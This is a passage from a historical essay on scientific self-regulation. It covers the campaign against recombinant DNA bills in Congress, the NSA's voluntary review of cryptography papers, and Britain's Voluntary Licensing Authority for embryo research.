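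### The bills in Congress and the campaign against them

Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the first federal bill in February 1977, and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced a companion bill in the House. Fredrickson counts 12 bills in the 1977–78 Congress. According to Johnson, the proposals ranged from licensing researchers and laboratories to a total moratorium until the risks had been assessed.

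The leading Senate bill, S. 1217, came from the Carter administration. A committee of federal agencies had drafted the proposal after concluding that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all research in the country. Kennedy introduced it on 1 April 1977. He had long distrusted the scientists' procedure. The legal article *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes his complaint that the participants at Asilomar were making public policy and "making it in private". Kennedy soon rewrote the bill. The new version would have set up a federal commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine violators up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the magazine Reason that was hostile to the bill. In the House, Paul Rogers, who chaired the subcommittee on health, led work on a separate bill.

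Researchers were slow to react to the proposed laws. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the bills, including their heavy penalties, and an angry public forum at the National Academy of Sciences two weeks later ended their remaining indifference. In March, according to Distillations, Berg said on television that raising the alarm had been right "in that time and place". In April Roy Curtiss, who had argued for tighter limits in 1974, wrote an open letter declaring work with K-12 harmless. In June, 137 participants in the Gordon Conference, where the public alarm had begun four years earlier, signed a letter warning Congress against restrictive legislation.

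Individual scientists also went to Washington. Stanley Cohen, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, published an article in *Science* arguing that the risks were mostly speculative and the benefits much more likely. In the Lasker Foundation's *Stanley N. Cohen Transforming Molecular Biology*, he recalls spending a lot of time with members of Congress and their staffs in an attempt to educate politicians scientifically. Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, lobbied for a milder law rather than none. The National Academy of Sciences resisted more firmly. At a hearing in September 1977, published as the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), the California health official Marc Lappé criticised the Academy for opposing further public involvement in regulating the research.

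Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a representative in Washington and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. Harvard would accept a federal law only if it strongly preempted local rules such as those of Cambridge, and it withdrew its support for Rogers's bill when an amendment weakened the preemption clause. Commercial secrecy was also a concern. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), a university patent administrator hoped for a regulator that would treat the "proprietary aspects" of university programmes properly, and offered to do "our lobbying bit".

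### What the new safety evidence showed

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about *E. coli* K-12. Molecular biologists had written the guidelines with little of this expertise. Studies they discussed at the meeting indicated that K-12 did not settle in the human gut and usually disappeared within days. Researchers had also tried and failed to make it cause disease by giving it genes from disease-causing bacteria. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to Fredrickson that participants unanimously thought inserting DNA in the laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain.

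This was good evidence about K-12 itself, but it did not settle the older worry that K-12 might pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria. Several participants wrote to the NIH after Falmouth to say that the group had not agreed that such transfer was unlikely. Gorbach's summary reached Congress months before the full papers were published, so legislators heard that the participants were unanimous but could not check what they had agreed on.

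Cohen, working with Shing Chang, produced the other important result by using gene splicing's cutting enzyme inside living *E. coli*. The enzyme cut the DNA, and the cells' own machinery joined the pieces, including fragments of mouse DNA, to plasmids. In September 1977, two months before the paper came out, Cohen told the NIH that recombinant molecules made with this enzyme were selected examples of something that happens in nature. If bacteria had been making such combinations for millions of years, laboratory versions seemed less likely to pose a new kind of danger.

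Chang and Cohen had chemically treated the bacteria to make them take up mouse DNA, so their experiment showed that cells could join foreign DNA but not how often this happened in a gut or a pond. Natural processes can also produce something harmful, as the spread of antibiotic resistance among bacteria shows. The result weakened the case for treating recombinant DNA as a special category but did not establish that any particular combination was safe.

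The historian Susan Wright, the main critic of how scientists used this evidence, argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that much uncertainty persisted throughout and that no policy followed from the science alone. In her account, the debate narrowed from a range of possible hazards to whether K-12 could start an epidemic, the easiest question to answer reassuringly. Her chapter covering Falmouth is called "Defusing the Controversy", and the one covering the fate of the bills is called "Derailing Legislation". The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* says that political interest in regulation rose and fell with perceptions of risk. Wright could agree, since she objects to how those perceptions formed.

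There is also some evidence that biologists faced pressure not to dissent. *Gene Envy* (1977), a polemical article in the Harvard Crimson, says that junior faculty at Harvard endangered their careers if they objected to senior colleagues' research. It quotes the biologist Ursula Goodenough, who left the controversy because she "didn't want to lay my head on this particular block". One person's testimony from one university cannot show how common such pressure was, but it is a reason not to treat biologists' silence as agreement.

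### How the bills died

At the end of September 1977, Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill, S. 1217, citing the new evidence. The Harvard Crimson attributed his reversal to a campaign in which scientists had "barraged" the press and Congress with claims that the research was safe. The bill had cleared committee but never reached the Senate floor.

Six weeks later the case for self-regulation looked much worse. Senator Adlai Stevenson III held hearings on a breach of the NIH guidelines at the University of California, San Francisco, where researchers had cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They had destroyed the clones and begun again with another plasmid, but the university's biosafety committee learned of the breach only months later, and the NIH learned of it from a journalist. Although the breach harmed nobody, Fredrickson concluded privately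 that the NIH would have to abandon its attempt at self-regulation unless a mild law overriding local rules was in place within six months.

Congressional staff were already drafting a similar bill. According to *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper by Zimmerman, an aide to Rogers's subcommittee, the bill would have applied the NIH's containment rules to all public and private work for two years. It provided for inspections, court orders and a $5,000 fine, and it allowed the health secretary to exempt experiments quickly once they were known to be safe. Fredrickson called it "the most promising solution yet proposed". Two House committees approved versions in the spring of 1978, but the bill, by then numbered H.R. 11192, never reached the floor either.

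Accounts of why Congress failed to act differ, partly because they describe different bills. McElheny points to animosity between Rogers and the chairman of the House commerce committee, where he says the legislation died. That may explain the delay in 1977, but not the fate of H.R. 11192, which the committee approved. Zimmerman blames the many amendments about procedural details and the vocal scientists who did not understand administrative law. He had helped with the legislation, so he may have been readier to blame its critics than its drafting. Preemption was a lasting obstacle because Kennedy defended the right of local governments to set stricter rules, while universities and many senators wanted a uniform standard. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the outcome to such divisions.

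Scientists' lobbying therefore helped to defeat the strict bills, but it was probably not enough to defeat the mild one. In May 1978 Kennedy and Stevenson asked the administration to extend the guidelines through an existing law on communicable disease, but the department's lawyers doubted that the law allowed this. In 1980 Stevenson introduced a bill that would have required only that privately funded laboratories notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on that either.

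### Relaxing the rules

The NIH's committee began revising the guidelines in January 1977, but the 1976 text contained no procedure for changing them. Critics asked for hearings and environmental reviews, and the rules hardly changed for two and a half years. The revision that took effect on 2 January 1979 exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and set out a public procedure for further changes. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, also took over appointments to the committee, which gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.

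Environmentalists suspected that the NIH wanted to soften the rules before Congress could write them into law. Jonathan King told Chira that Fredrickson had told a meeting he wanted the changes approved first. Bernard Talbot, an NIH spokesman, replied that the proposals were older than the legislation then before Congress. King also complained that the agency had no risk assessment programme. It had one important study under way, in which Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and tested whether the bacteria could infect mice. Opponents had sued to stop the work, but a judge ruled against them in March 1978. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected, but the results came out after the NIH had first relaxed the rules. The NIH did not propose a general programme of risk assessment until April 1979.

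In January 1980 the NIH relaxed containment requirements for many experiments with E. coli K-12, which about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used, and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of the NIH. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 experiments from the guidelines.

David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell, who had attended, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The government published their proposal in March 1981. Berg agreed with it, and by then he feared government intrusion into research more than the experiments. But a working group objected to making the rules voluntary, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, proposed an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH money and required prior review of some experiments. In February 1982 the committee, which now included outsiders, backed her by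 17 votes to 3, defeating an attempt to abolish the controls by the scientists who had done most to start them.

The hazards debated at Asilomar have not appeared. Fredrickson noted their absence after 15 years, and Walters wrote in 2000 that the research had turned out to pose no unique dangers. The years after 1981 are the most informative, because laboratories everywhere used K-12 without the special precautions, and any harmful effect common enough to matter would probably have been noticed. There is less evidence about the safety of experiments with toxin genes or dangerous microbes, because researchers continued to handle those under tighter rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported that in 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment judged the early fears ill-founded on the whole but would not call the techniques "totally without risk".

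### Low risk or a wish to keep control

Many scientists have said that the risks proved low, so the NIH could relax its rules and Congress had no need to act. Critics have said that biologists used self-regulation to keep control of their field. Much of what happened fits both accounts. By 1977, people who had raised the alarm were working to head off the strictest provisions in the proposed bills. Sullivan reported that year, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, that new findings had convinced them the work could be safe. The bills lost momentum just as reassuring evidence arrived. The NIH eased its guidelines after a strict law had become less likely, but by then it also knew more about *E. coli* K-12.

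Some of the timing supports the low-risk account. The committee started its revision a month before the first bill, and Walters writes that other industrial countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same pace as the United States. Wright instead attributes the parallel with Britain to the fear that strict countries would lose a new industry to lenient ones. The low-risk account fits less well with the scientists' opposition to the bills, which was well under way by April 1977, before Falmouth and Cohen's experiments. The evidence from these strengthened the scientists' campaign but did not start it.

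The content of the bills points more clearly to a concern with control. Zimmerman says that nobody in the negotiations proposed safety standards other than the NIH's. Believing that the risk was low was a reason to weaken those standards whoever enforced them, but it does not explain why a researcher would accept them from the NIH and reject them from Kennedy's commission. The scientists' best answer was that a statute would be harder to amend as knowledge improved. That was a serious objection to S. 1217 but a weak one to the interim bill, which would have expired after two years and let the secretary grant exemptions by order.

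Falling estimates of risk therefore justify relaxing the guidelines better than they justify the absence of a law. But those who wanted to keep control still accepted some government oversight. Fredrickson endorsed the interim bill, Harvard would have accepted a federal law that overrode Cambridge's, and most researchers accepted supervision by the agency that funded them.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, call the outcome four decades of successful self-regulation and credit researchers' openness and real concern for public health. Academic laboratories were self-regulated only loosely, because the NIH could take away their grants. The term fits companies better, because only their promise held them to the guidelines, except in places with their own ordinances. If the K-12 strain had been dangerous, that promise would have been the public's main protection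 against an accident in a company laboratory.

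## Voluntary review of cryptography papers in the United States from 1977

In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned American researchers in cryptography, the study of secret codes, that publishing their work might be a crime. The NSA deciphers foreign communications and protects the secret communications of the United States. In 1981 a panel drawn mostly from universities and scientific societies proposed a compromise in which researchers could choose to show the agency their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice. Some took part for years, but the practice faded as the field grew.

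### Why the agency was alarmed

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced work on codes. People who wanted to exchange coded messages generally had to agree on a secret key beforehand, which was impractical for strangers using computer networks. In 1976 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published a solution called public-key cryptography, in which each user has two related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encode a message with the public key, but only the private key will decode it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon devised a practical version, known as RSA.

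Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and the NSA's former director, reports that 7,000 people asked MIT for the technical report after *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977. According to a declassified NSA history he quotes, the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified but accepted that they had worked it out without access to secret material.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists three fears behind the government's wish to limit publication. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not easily break, or learn that their existing codes were weak and replace them. Published research might also help them attack American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Some of the government's equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines meant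 to last until 2030.

There was also a security argument for publishing. Banks and other businesses were starting to send valuable data over telephone lines, and without good codes they were exposed to fraud and sabotage. Hellman made this case to Stanford's lawyer in 1977, writing that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security.

### The letter, the patents and the grants

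In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that articles and talks on cryptography might break the law on arms exports, because foreigners could read or hear them. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

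Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but admitted that others disagreed. Hellman recalled him saying that the university would defend the researchers in court, but could not pay their fines or go to jail for them. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman presented the work of two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, while they stood beside him on stage. The government took no action. Hellman had tried earlier to avoid subjects that would trouble the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid.

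The NSA was officially involved in the next dispute. In April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, the government lifted both orders within months. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director since the summer of 1977, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, since the material had already appeared in print. But he had personally approved the scrambler order after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security.

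Research money was the third source of conflict. In 1977, NSA officials suggested to the National Science Foundation (NSF) that they had control over all work on cryptography, although the foundation's lawyers had already looked for a law granting that control and found none. The NSF agreed to send the agency relevant grant proposals for comment, but would not accept advice to reject one without an explanation. In 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his project, and Inman offered NSA money instead. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency would classify his results.

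The White House eventually decided that both the NSF and the NSA would fund cryptography research. Adleman's NSF grant required him to report any results that might need classifying and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. When Rivest applied for a grant, MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version. It considered the condition unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it circulated them to other specialists for comment.

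### Inman's case for legal controls

Inman asked an internal panel what to do about outside research. The panel considered doing nothing, seeking new legislation, or trying voluntary cooperation from companies and universities, and it advised against doing nothing. In January 1979 Inman made his case in public, which no previous NSA director had done. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, quotes him as saying that while some people worried that the government had too much power over private work on codes, "my concern is that the government has too little".

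He had in mind something like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. He accepted that the controls would cover only a central core of information, that the government would have to prove its case in court, and that anyone who lost money would receive compensation. The American Association for the Advancement of Science responded with a resolution against any government restriction on unclassified knowledge (reproduced in Banisar, 1999, *Stopping Science*).

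According to a 1994 report by Susan Landau and colleagues for USACM, the US policy committee of a society of computer scientists, Inman's position was that the NSA would seek a law limiting publication unless someone found another satisfactory solution. Inman thus openly threatened regulation while inviting researchers to avert it.

The threat of government regulation was weaker than it looked. In May 1978 the Justice Department had privately advised the White House that using the arms export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas was unconstitutional, although a carefully drafted review system might be lawful. Inman rejected that opinion, which did not bind him. But according to the NSA's own history, his proposed bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the military's control over anything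 that affected academic freedom.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The NSF paid for the group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel, and Davida, who represented the IEEE's Computer Society. Werner Baum, the chairman, had been chancellor at Milwaukee when Davida received his secrecy order. Ira Michael Heyman, a law professor about to become chancellor at Berkeley, was co-chairman. The other members came from a professors' association and from societies of engineers, computer scientists and mathematicians. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who observed one meeting, complained that few of them knew any cryptology and that some had worked for the NSA as consultants.

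None of the members sought security clearance, so they could not examine the agency's evidence of danger. Schwartz suggested that they assume for the time being that publication could sometimes harm national security. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to work out a system for restraining publication and then decide whether they wanted it.

The NSA proposed a compulsory system. As Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, describes it, an author would have needed a licence to publish anything likely to have a "discernible adverse impact" on national security, and publishing without one would have been a crime. The proposal mentioned review by judges but did not define the information it covered. The group rejected it, partly because members felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because they expected researchers to cooperate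 more readily with a voluntary arrangement. They proposed a trial that would work as follows:

1. The NSA would consult the scientific societies, decide which subjects to cover, and invite authors to submit papers on them.
2. An author who agreed would send a manuscript to the agency at the same time as to a journal.
3. The agency would return it promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and would explain them as far as it could.
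4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal could then publish the paper as they liked, whatever the agency or the committee had recommended.

An earlier draft would have gone further by having the committee advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop publication.

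The circumstances suggest that the group's members supported a voluntary scheme to forestall a law, though their stated reasons do not establish this. The NSA had told them of a danger it could not describe and had made clear that it wanted legal powers. The researchers had not discovered the danger in their own work, as Berg's colleagues believed they had in 1974. If the NSA's history is right about the bill's prospects, the researchers may have been making concessions to avoid a law that had little chance of passing.

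### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member who refused to support the proposal, and he wrote a minority report opposing any restraints. He objected, among other things, that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in a working system. He had told a congressional hearing in 1980 that microprocessors let people turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight. A rule confined to applications would therefore also cover some mathematics.

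Davida also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as proof that scientists accepted the need for controls. He thought voluntary limits could make a law easier to pass, because scientists would have conceded the principle and could argue only about enforcement. The usual theory of forestalling assumes instead that voluntary limits make a law seem less necessary.

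Pierce reports that when many researchers declined to cooperate, the National Security Agency threatened to enforce restrictive laws. In August 1982 the Departments of State, Commerce and Defense used arms export rules to force the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from a conference on optical engineering in San Diego.

### Forty-six papers

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure and judged that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. He estimates that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so even over two full years the 46 would be nearly a quarter of its output. Pierce nevertheless maintains that the scheme failed and that researchers "all but officially ignored" it, a phrase he took from a book published in 1982, when the trial had barely begun. Wallerstein had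 testimony from Hellman and Rivest, among others, and his count is the better evidence for the early period.

The NSA was still not satisfied. It disliked the precedent set by a system that authors could ignore, and it worried that a journal might print a paper while NSA reviewers were still reading it. Most of all it feared a "blockbuster", a single paper with a discovery so important that publishing it would do serious damage. The agency still had this fear after finding 44 of 46 papers harmless, because authors who expected to object to its advice did not have to ask for it.

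Wallerstein cautions that cryptography was an unusual field. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and troublesome papers were rare. The NSA used cryptography itself and employed people who could understand a new result, so it could clear most papers without much delay. A government office asked to screen all of biology or physics would have had neither advantage. Cryptographers faced reviewers who might know more than they did, rather than the uninformed inspectors that the biologists at Asilomar had dreaded.

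The agency's expertise came with a conflict of interest. Its job included reading other people's messages, so it had reason to object to a good code as well as to a dangerous disclosure. It also could not always explain an objection without revealing a secret. The group tried to address this problem with an appeal committee made up mostly of outsiders, although the right to publish regardless protected authors much more.

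### How the scheme ended

No one appears to have formally closed the scheme. Landau and colleagues wrote in the USACM report that the two-year trial was still running after fourteen years. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also describes it as still in effect, but relies on that report for the results. In 1999 Banisar wrote that almost no cryptographers submitted papers except those with ties to the NSA. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the process lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. These accounts are compatible if the procedure remained available after most researchers had stopped using it. Companies and universities were training and hiring many more cryptographers, who had less reason to know about an arrangement made in 1981 or to feel bound by it.

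The government never imposed compulsory review of all cryptography papers, so Davida's fear did not come true on this point. The voluntary scheme is probably only part of the reason, since constitutional objections and the lack of support in Congress would have obstructed a law anyway. The government kept other powers. In 1996 it still required licences to export most strong encryption products, and Corrigan-Gibbs argues that the NSA turned to research funding and national technical standards, where it had far more control than over publication.

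The scheme seems to have changed little of what researchers published. Landau and colleagues found that the NSA had suggested minor changes to some papers and that a few authors had withheld work at its request. Such requests were rare, they found, and had no lasting chilling effect. Shamir thanked the NSA for helping behind the scenes to lift a secrecy order on one of his patent applications. Other researchers refused, as they were free to do. MDWiki's *George Davida* cites an August 1989 *New York Times* report about a paper on codes that was released despite official objections. In the report, Davida accused the NSA of having "bullied the academic community".

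It is hard to tell whether withholding a few papers made anyone safer, because their contents are unknown. The ideas that had most alarmed the NSA, public-key cryptography and RSA, were in print before the review began. Inman later said the damage had been smaller than he expected, which he attributed to weak demand. Good systems became available, but few people outside governments wanted them, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected.

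Both main opponents came to doubt their own conduct. Hellman admitted that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego, telling himself to "forget about what's right" because he would never again have so much influence. He still thought his technical predictions had been correct. Inman had come to worry about the theft of secrets, including parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet, from poorly protected private computers. He said that if he had the decision to make again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to companies as well as to the government.

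## Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority for embryo research, 1985–1991

In 1985 two British medical bodies began to license research on human embryos, although no law required a licence. Parliament was then close to banning the research. American biologists and cryptographers had mostly hoped to avoid a statute, but British embryologists accepted that one was coming and campaigned for a law that would allow their work under licence instead of banning it.

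### IVF and the Warnock report

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins egg and sperm in a laboratory, and doctors then place the embryo in a woman's uterus. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in 1978. IVF also gave researchers human embryos to study, which many people found disturbing. Peter Braude, a clinician who worked on embryos at Cambridge, recalled in a 2023 talk reported by the Progress Educational Trust that even the British Medical Association had considered such experiments "unprofessional". He could compare the reaction to Brown's birth only with the response to the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

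In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) records that nearly 300 organisations and specialists sent the committee evidence, and that members of the public sent 695 submissions. The committee's report of July 1984 recommended that Parliament allow research on embryos, including embryos created for the purpose, but only under licence from a new statutory authority. It also recommended making the unauthorised use of an embryo a crime.

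The committee also recommended that nobody keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about that time. The limit restricted researchers very little. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent advisory body, nobody could yet keep a human embryo alive for that long when the limit later became law.

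### The memo of November 1984

When the House of Lords debated the report on 31 October 1984, most of the peers who spoke opposed embryo research, and several compared it to abortion. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) traced the scientists' response in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*. Martin Johnson had been one of the Cambridge embryologists who campaigned against a ban, so the article is partly a participant's history, but it relies mainly on archival documents from the time.

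The most revealing of these is a memo that Joan Box, an official at the Medical Research Council (MRC), hurriedly wrote to a senior colleague on 6 November. An MRC advisory group had drafted a reply to Warnock that explained why research was necessary and suggested that the MRC join the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists in setting up "voluntary interim licensing arrangements". Box reported that the college's president, Malcolm Macnaughton, was concerned about the strength of feeling in the Lords, and that several scientists wanted urgent work on public relations. She had also heard that Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and planned to ask both bodies for voluntary self-regulation. A week later Macnaughton and three others met at the MRC and agreed to recommend a voluntary authority.

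Box wrote her memo for a colleague, not for the public, and treated licensing, publicity and the threat of a moratorium as parts of one problem. The memo is therefore good evidence that the two bodies wanted to prevent a halt to research. It does not establish that the idea began with that aim, because the advisory group had met on 5 October, before the hostile debate, and Warnock had already recommended licensing. Unlike Bobby Inman, who had wanted legal powers over cryptography, Fowler seems to have wanted a voluntary scheme to reduce the pressure for a halt.

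### Powell's bill

On 5 December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. It would have banned the creation or possession of IVF embryos except to help a named woman bear a child. Two doctors would have had to apply for the minister's approval of the treatment, and the minister could not have approved research.

The House of Commons debated the bill on 15 February 1985, after MPs had presented petitions against embryo research with a reported 2 million signatures. Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, quotes Powell as saying that reading the Warnock report had filled him with "revulsion and repugnance". He was also indignant that Parliament might hand its judgement to "a body of persons, however eminent or distinguished", who would decide case by case. MPs voted for the bill by 238 to 66.

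Newspapers had reported the plan for a voluntary authority three weeks earlier, and the MRC's head, James Gowans, had defended the research in *The Times* the day before the debate. Neither prevented a large defeat. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation. But many of Powell's supporters believed that destroying an embryo was wrong however carefully a scientist did it, so better supervision could not satisfy them.

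The bill failed because of parliamentary procedure. A bill from an individual MP gets little debating time unless the government provides more. Braude and other researchers sat in the corridors of Parliament at night, writing briefs for MPs who were trying to amend the bill. Later, opponents made long speeches to prevent a vote, and on 7 June the bill's supporters failed to get extra time.

### Members, licences and sanctions

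The authority began work in March 1985, while Powell's bill was still before Parliament. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1985) lists its 13 members, including Dame Mary Donaldson as chairman. The MRC and the Royal College each nominated four people, all doctors or scientists. The two bodies jointly chose four more from other backgrounds: the psychologist Penelope Leach, the theologian Gordon Dunstan, the former ombudsman Sir Cecil Clothier and the actress Susan Hampshire. Outsiders therefore had more influence than at Asilomar, although the medical bodies had selected them.

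The authority was not independent of the campaign for research. Macnaughton and the embryologist Anne McLaren, who had served on Warnock's committee, lobbied Parliament while they were members. Its secretary was K. I. Gibson of the MRC's head office, apparently the same Keith Gibson whom the MRC assigned that spring to help the lobbyists. The MRC was also paying for three projects on early human embryos in April 1985, according to Hansard, so it was helping to run a body that regulated work it funded.

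The authority licensed both fertility treatment and research. Centres applied with their research proposals, and members normally visited them before deciding, according to AIM25's archive catalogue, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. The authority cost £82,000 to run in its first year, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1986).

The authority's main sanction was to refuse a licence. A clinic that carried on without one broke no law, but researchers who depended on the MRC or the good opinion of colleagues had reason to comply. The authority probably rejected some applicants, since the Royal College's administrators and archivists agreed in 1999 to destroy the unsuccessful applications. That decision makes it hard for historians to check how strict the authority was.

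### The dispute over the "pre-embryo"

The authority published its first report in April 1986. In response, an editorial in the conservative magazine The Spectator (1986) accused the medical profession of creating the body "to lend respectability to experiments on human embryos". The editorial noted that 15 of the 25 clinics offering IVF did no experiments, and argued that the authority had needlessly tied a popular treatment to unpopular research. The authority had written that it did not want "restrictive and rigid guidelines" and that local ethics committees could agree their own house rules. The editorial concluded that the public was being told everything was under control, while scientists were being told they could do anything that would not cause a scandal.

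The magazine also objected that the authority had begun to use "pre-embryo" for the first two weeks of development, although Warnock's committee had said "embryo" throughout. The editorial accepted that scientists might sincerely prefer the new term, but called it "thoroughly dishonest" if they meant it to hide the continuity of human life from conception.

McLaren had already defended the term in a letter to *Nature*. She wrote that embryologists had traditionally used "embryo" only for what forms at the primitive streak stage. She said that, as the only embryologist on Warnock's committee, she had been wrong not to insist on a clear term. She had missed the first meeting, when the committee chose to use "embryo" for every stage.

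The distinction had a scientific reason, but the timing supports the critics. Researchers officially adopted the term only after MPs had voted heavily to protect embryos, and it covered exactly the stage they wanted to study. Even if McLaren was right about usage, a name could not settle whether the two-week-old entity deserved protection. Parliament did not adopt the distinction, and the 1990 Act uses "embryo" both before and after the primitive streak appears.

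The charge about respectability is harder to answer. The two bodies did want the public to accept embryo research, and Box's memo shows them discussing how to achieve this. But they were offering supervision where there had been none, and the government had given them nothing firmer to follow. The Spectator itself blamed ministers for avoiding the question, and asked them to find time for a new bill, closely resembling Powell's, from the MP Ken Hargreaves.

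### From interim body to statute

The authority's founders described it as a stopgap until Parliament legislated. In December 1986 the government consulted on a statutory licensing authority, and Braude says that 70% of responses favoured one of the kind Warnock had recommended. The government set out the proposed law in a White Paper in 1987. Late in 1988 the Voluntary Licensing Authority became the Interim Licensing Authority.

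The main difference from the recombinant DNA dispute is that British researchers used voluntary licensing as a trial version of the law they preferred, whereas scientists in that dispute cited their existing rules as a reason to reject new laws. Supporting a statute also served the British researchers' own interests, because a licensing act would protect them from prosecution and make a ban harder to revive. By 1987 they had good reason to want that protection. The White Paper left MPs to choose between licensed research and a near-total ban, and The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo* reported that earlier votes suggested four in five would side with the embryo.

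The researchers' campaign had begun in the winter of 1984. Braude, Johnson and their colleague Hester Pratt had just started a five-year programme on human and animal embryos, and Powell's bill would have made much of it illegal. They wrote to MPs and newspapers and joined forces with the Birth Control Campaign, an experienced lobbying group. In November 1985 the researchers and their allies founded a permanent organisation called Progress, which won the support of several disability charities.

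Their most effective argument was the prospect of preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which doctors would test an embryo for an inherited disease a few days after fertilisation and transfer it only if it was unaffected. An opinion poll in April 1985 found that support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when interviewers mentioned that it might help eliminate genetic disease. The argument also divided opponents of the research. Powell approved of testing embryos and insisted that his bill would allow it. As a result, he lost the support of the chairman of an association of anti-abortion lawyers. By January 1988, a Progress briefing for MPs had five lines on IVF treatment and 28 on preventing disability.

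Theodosiou and Johnson argue that politics also drove the science. Few researchers were much interested in testing human embryos before 1985. In an article submitted in July 1984, McLaren herself called it a last resort. In March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill, she and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that the means to do it were "just around the corner". Opponents demanded to see actual projects, and from 1986 researchers held meetings on the technique and began to develop it. New ways of copying tiny amounts of DNA also made the work more practical, but Theodosiou and Johnson point out that the change in attitude came first. The threat of a ban may therefore have led researchers to take up work that would help prevent it.

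Five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990, Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies after such tests. Winston believed this had changed MPs' minds. The sociologist Michael Mulkay, whose history Hammond-Browning summarises, gives more weight to the scientists' united campaign and the growing divisions among religious groups. Neither explanation depends much on the voluntary authority. The authority may have given ministers a working model and weakened the claim that embryo research was out of control, but the February 1985 vote suggests that supervision alone would not have persuaded Parliament.

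The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which became law in November 1990, made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. It also put criminal penalties behind the voluntary system's central limit, setting the research limit at 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. A statutory regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), took over in 1991, replacing the voluntary system after about six years.

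### Embryo models and the 14-day limit in 2026

Researchers can now get human stem cells to assemble into structures that resemble parts or stages of an early embryo. The 1990 Act does not directly cover these embryo models, because making them does not involve fertilising an egg. In July 2024 a working group published voluntary rules for them, Cambridge Reproduction's *Code of Practice*. The Progress Educational Trust, which grew out of the 1985 campaign, was a partner in the project.

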